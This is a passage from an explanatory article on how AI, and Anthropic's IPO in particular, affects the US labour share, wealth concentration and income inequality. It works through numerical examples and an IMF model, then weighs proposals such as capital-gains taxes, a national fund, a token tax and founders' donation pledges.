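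On most measures, the US labour share has drifted down since about 2000, so AI can't explain most of the decline. The profits of AI developers are still too small to affect it much. One percent of US income is more than $300 billion a year, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Chipmakers and cloud companies earn far more, and some of their recent profits clearly come from AI.

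AI could also lower the labour share by letting other companies spend less on wages. The evidence for this is weak, since even the fall in young people's employment has several possible causes. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found that young people's employment in the industries most exposed to AI had fallen by about 16%, relative to older workers and other industries. By the same measure, it fell by 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 one, long before generative AI. AI may still have caused the recent fall, but the pattern alone can't prove it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI has contributed to the fall in the labour share.

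These figures exclude the rise in Anthropic's value. National income includes what people and companies earn from current production, but not gains on shares they already own. When Anthropic's share price rose from $73.85 to $123.18, each founder became almost $12 billion richer on paper, but that gain didn't change the labour share.

### Who owns American shares

Gains on shares do count in household wealth, which the Federal Reserve tracks in its Distributional Financial Accounts. In 2025 the wealthiest 1% of US households owned nearly a third of all household wealth, the wealthiest tenth about two-thirds, and the bottom half about 2.5%. Shares were even more concentrated, with the wealthiest tenth owning almost 90% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold outside workplace pensions, and the bottom half about 1%.

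The top 1%'s share of wealth rose from about 23% in 1989 to nearly 32% in late 2025, and most of that increase came before ChatGPT. AI companies have driven much of the rise in share prices since then, so AI has probably increased the top 1%'s share somewhat. Property prices, interest rates and the value of companies unrelated to AI also affect that share, and separating these effects would require knowing how each household's portfolio had changed.

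The new fortunes at Anthropic come from AI. AI has also added to the concentration of US wealth as a whole, but by an unmeasured amount. Claims that AI has contributed to the falling labour share are mostly guesswork.

### More equal pay, less equal income

AI could narrow the gaps between workers and still concentrate income overall. Suppose the same tenth of the population receives 30% of all pay and 90% of all capital income, such as dividends and profits. Pay makes up 60 of every 100 units of income. AI then reduces this group's part of pay to 25%, while total pay falls to 50:

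| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay | 60 | 50 |
| Top tenth's pay | 30% of 60 = 18 | 25% of 50 = 12.5 |
| Total capital income | 40 | 50 |
| Top tenth's capital income | 90% of 40 = 36 | 90% of 50 = 45 |
| Top tenth's total | 54 | 57.5 |

With all income included, the group has gained 3.5 units from everybody else. A researcher with only payroll data would report that inequality had fallen.

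The result depends on who owns the capital. If the top tenth received only half of capital income, its total would fall from 38 to 37.5. In this example, the group's share of all income rises if it receives more than 55% of capital income and falls if it receives less. The example also assumes that the best-paid people own the most capital. If the top earners and the largest owners were often different people, such as young programmers and retired landlords, many high earners would lose pay without gaining much from their investments.

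Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) model a similar effect in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They combine data on households' jobs and assets with a model in which AI takes over some tasks and makes people better at others. It has three main steps:

1. Earlier automation mostly replaced lower-paid work. AI can do many tasks in highly paid jobs, so replacing people in those tasks narrows wage gaps.
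2. Two things work against this. Many highly paid people also do tasks at which AI makes them more productive, and they own more assets, so they gain when AI raises the return on capital.
3. Firms choose how much AI to adopt. Replacing an expensive task saves more money, so firms adopt more AI than they would if it replaced cheap tasks, and the return on capital rises further.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how the first two steps can offset each other. A lawyer earns $100,000 and has $500,000 in investments, and a carer earns $30,000 and has $20,000 in investments. Investments return 4%, so their total incomes are $120,000 and $30,800. AI then cuts the lawyer's pay by a tenth and raises the return to 7%. The lawyer's pay falls from 3.3 to 3 times the carer's, but their total incomes are now $125,000 and $31,400, so the ratio between them rises from 3.9 to almost 4. If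 both save part of their investment income, the gap in their wealth will grow each year.

These results come from a model, not from observation. They depend on AI replacing well-paid work faster than it helps the people who do it, and on the return to capital staying high as companies build more data centres.

An earlier version of Meng and Chen's paper contained another model, with two regimes. AI makes workers more alike in both, but overall inequality falls in one and rises in the other. It rises when AI adds value to assets that few people own, such as a popular platform, a large customer base or the AI model itself. The change from one regime to the other resembles the turning point in the example above, though Meng and Chen derived it from how firms and workers behave. They have since replaced that version with their study of young workers, which has no such model. The two regimes are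 useful for reasoning about ownership, but they aren't a finding about the economy.

The stock-image marketplace resembles the second regime because it probably gained while its typical seller lost. Upwork could fit either regime, since any savings may have gone to its clients, many of which are small businesses rather than large shareholders.

### Reasons to doubt that owners will win

A share price is a forecast of future profits and can be badly wrong. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, warns against judging the offering by its first two volatile weeks. The size of Anthropic's commitments is a better reason for caution. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Mowshowitz puts all the computing commitments at about $800 billion. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford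 University told Cameron that Anthropic had only just begun to make an operating profit, on thin margins. If revenue stops growing, the company will still owe most of the money it has committed.

Anthropic's finances are less bad than the headline loss of about $80 billion suggests. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to revaluing notes that convert into shares. If a note converts into 100 shares and the share price rises from $10 to $50, the company records $4,000 more debt, although it hasn't paid anybody. Even without that loss, Anthropic would still need to earn large profits to justify a trillion-dollar valuation.

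Competition could take those profits away. In Rosen's example of the two writers, a rival who gave away a slightly worse story kept the star's price very low. Open models, which anyone can download and run, could do the same to AI companies. If a customer values the best model's work at $100 and a free model's at $80, the best model's owner can charge at most $20 more than it costs to run the free one. Tsoukalas thinks Chinese developers could become a serious threat to Anthropic. Chipmakers and cloud companies are better protected because running a free model still takes computing power.

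Lower prices would benefit customers, and income statistics mostly miss such gains. A novelist who would have paid £1,000 for editing but uses a free chatbot instead is £1,000 better off, though their recorded income is the same. This is a strong objection to counting every freelancer's loss as an AI company's gain. The editor who used to earn that £1,000 is still worse off, because they save much less than that by using free AI.

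Millions of ordinary savers indirectly own a little of Anthropic, because most pension funds and index funds hold shares in Amazon and Google. But the savers with the largest holdings gain most. If AI raises share prices by 10%, a household with $50,000 in a pension gains $5,000, a household with $5 million gains $500,000, and a household with no savings gains nothing. Pension funds spread the ownership of AI beyond its founders, but it is almost certainly still very unequal, judging by the Federal Reserve's figures.

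### Proposals for sharing the gains

Governments could tax gains on shares more heavily. The US normally taxes a gain only when the owner sells, and heirs owe nothing on gains made before they inherited, so a founder who never sells may never pay. Taxing gains every year would close this gap and fall mainly on the wealthiest households, but it is difficult because share prices move so much. A 25% tax assessed on the whole value of an Anthropic share at its December high would be about $31, or 42% of the share's value at its November low.

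Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, proposed that large companies give 2.5% of their value each year to a national fund, which would pay every adult. They could pay in shares, so a company with little cash could still contribute. At the offer price, Anthropic's existing shares would have provided about $28 billion, several times its half-year cash flow but only about $100 for each American adult. The fund would therefore have to include many other companies, most of which have little to do with AI. It would broaden ownership, which is what matters in the two-regime model. Critics can reply that the levy would discourage investment and encourage companies to move abroad, and that politicians might interfere in companies the fund partly owned.

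In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax" that would give the government a small percentage of what AI companies earn each time somebody uses a model. The tax would be easy to collect and would raise more money as AI use grew. But companies would probably pass some of it on to customers, including the beginners for whom cheap AI is most useful, and people who run an open model on their own computers would pay nothing.

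AI companies could also pay the people whose books, pictures and code they used to train their models. This would directly help some of the workers who have lost income and recognize their contribution to the product. The amounts might be small, since $5 billion a year shared equally among 10 million people would be $500 each. Payments in proportion to past work or sales would go mostly to established creators and large publishers. Newcomers whose work isn't in the training data would get nothing.

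Wealthy owners can give money away without waiting for a law. Fore quotes Amodei's warning about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. But pledges bind only the people who choose to make them, and the donors decide who benefits. A donation to medical research may do a great deal of good without replacing any income that a translator or illustrator has lost.
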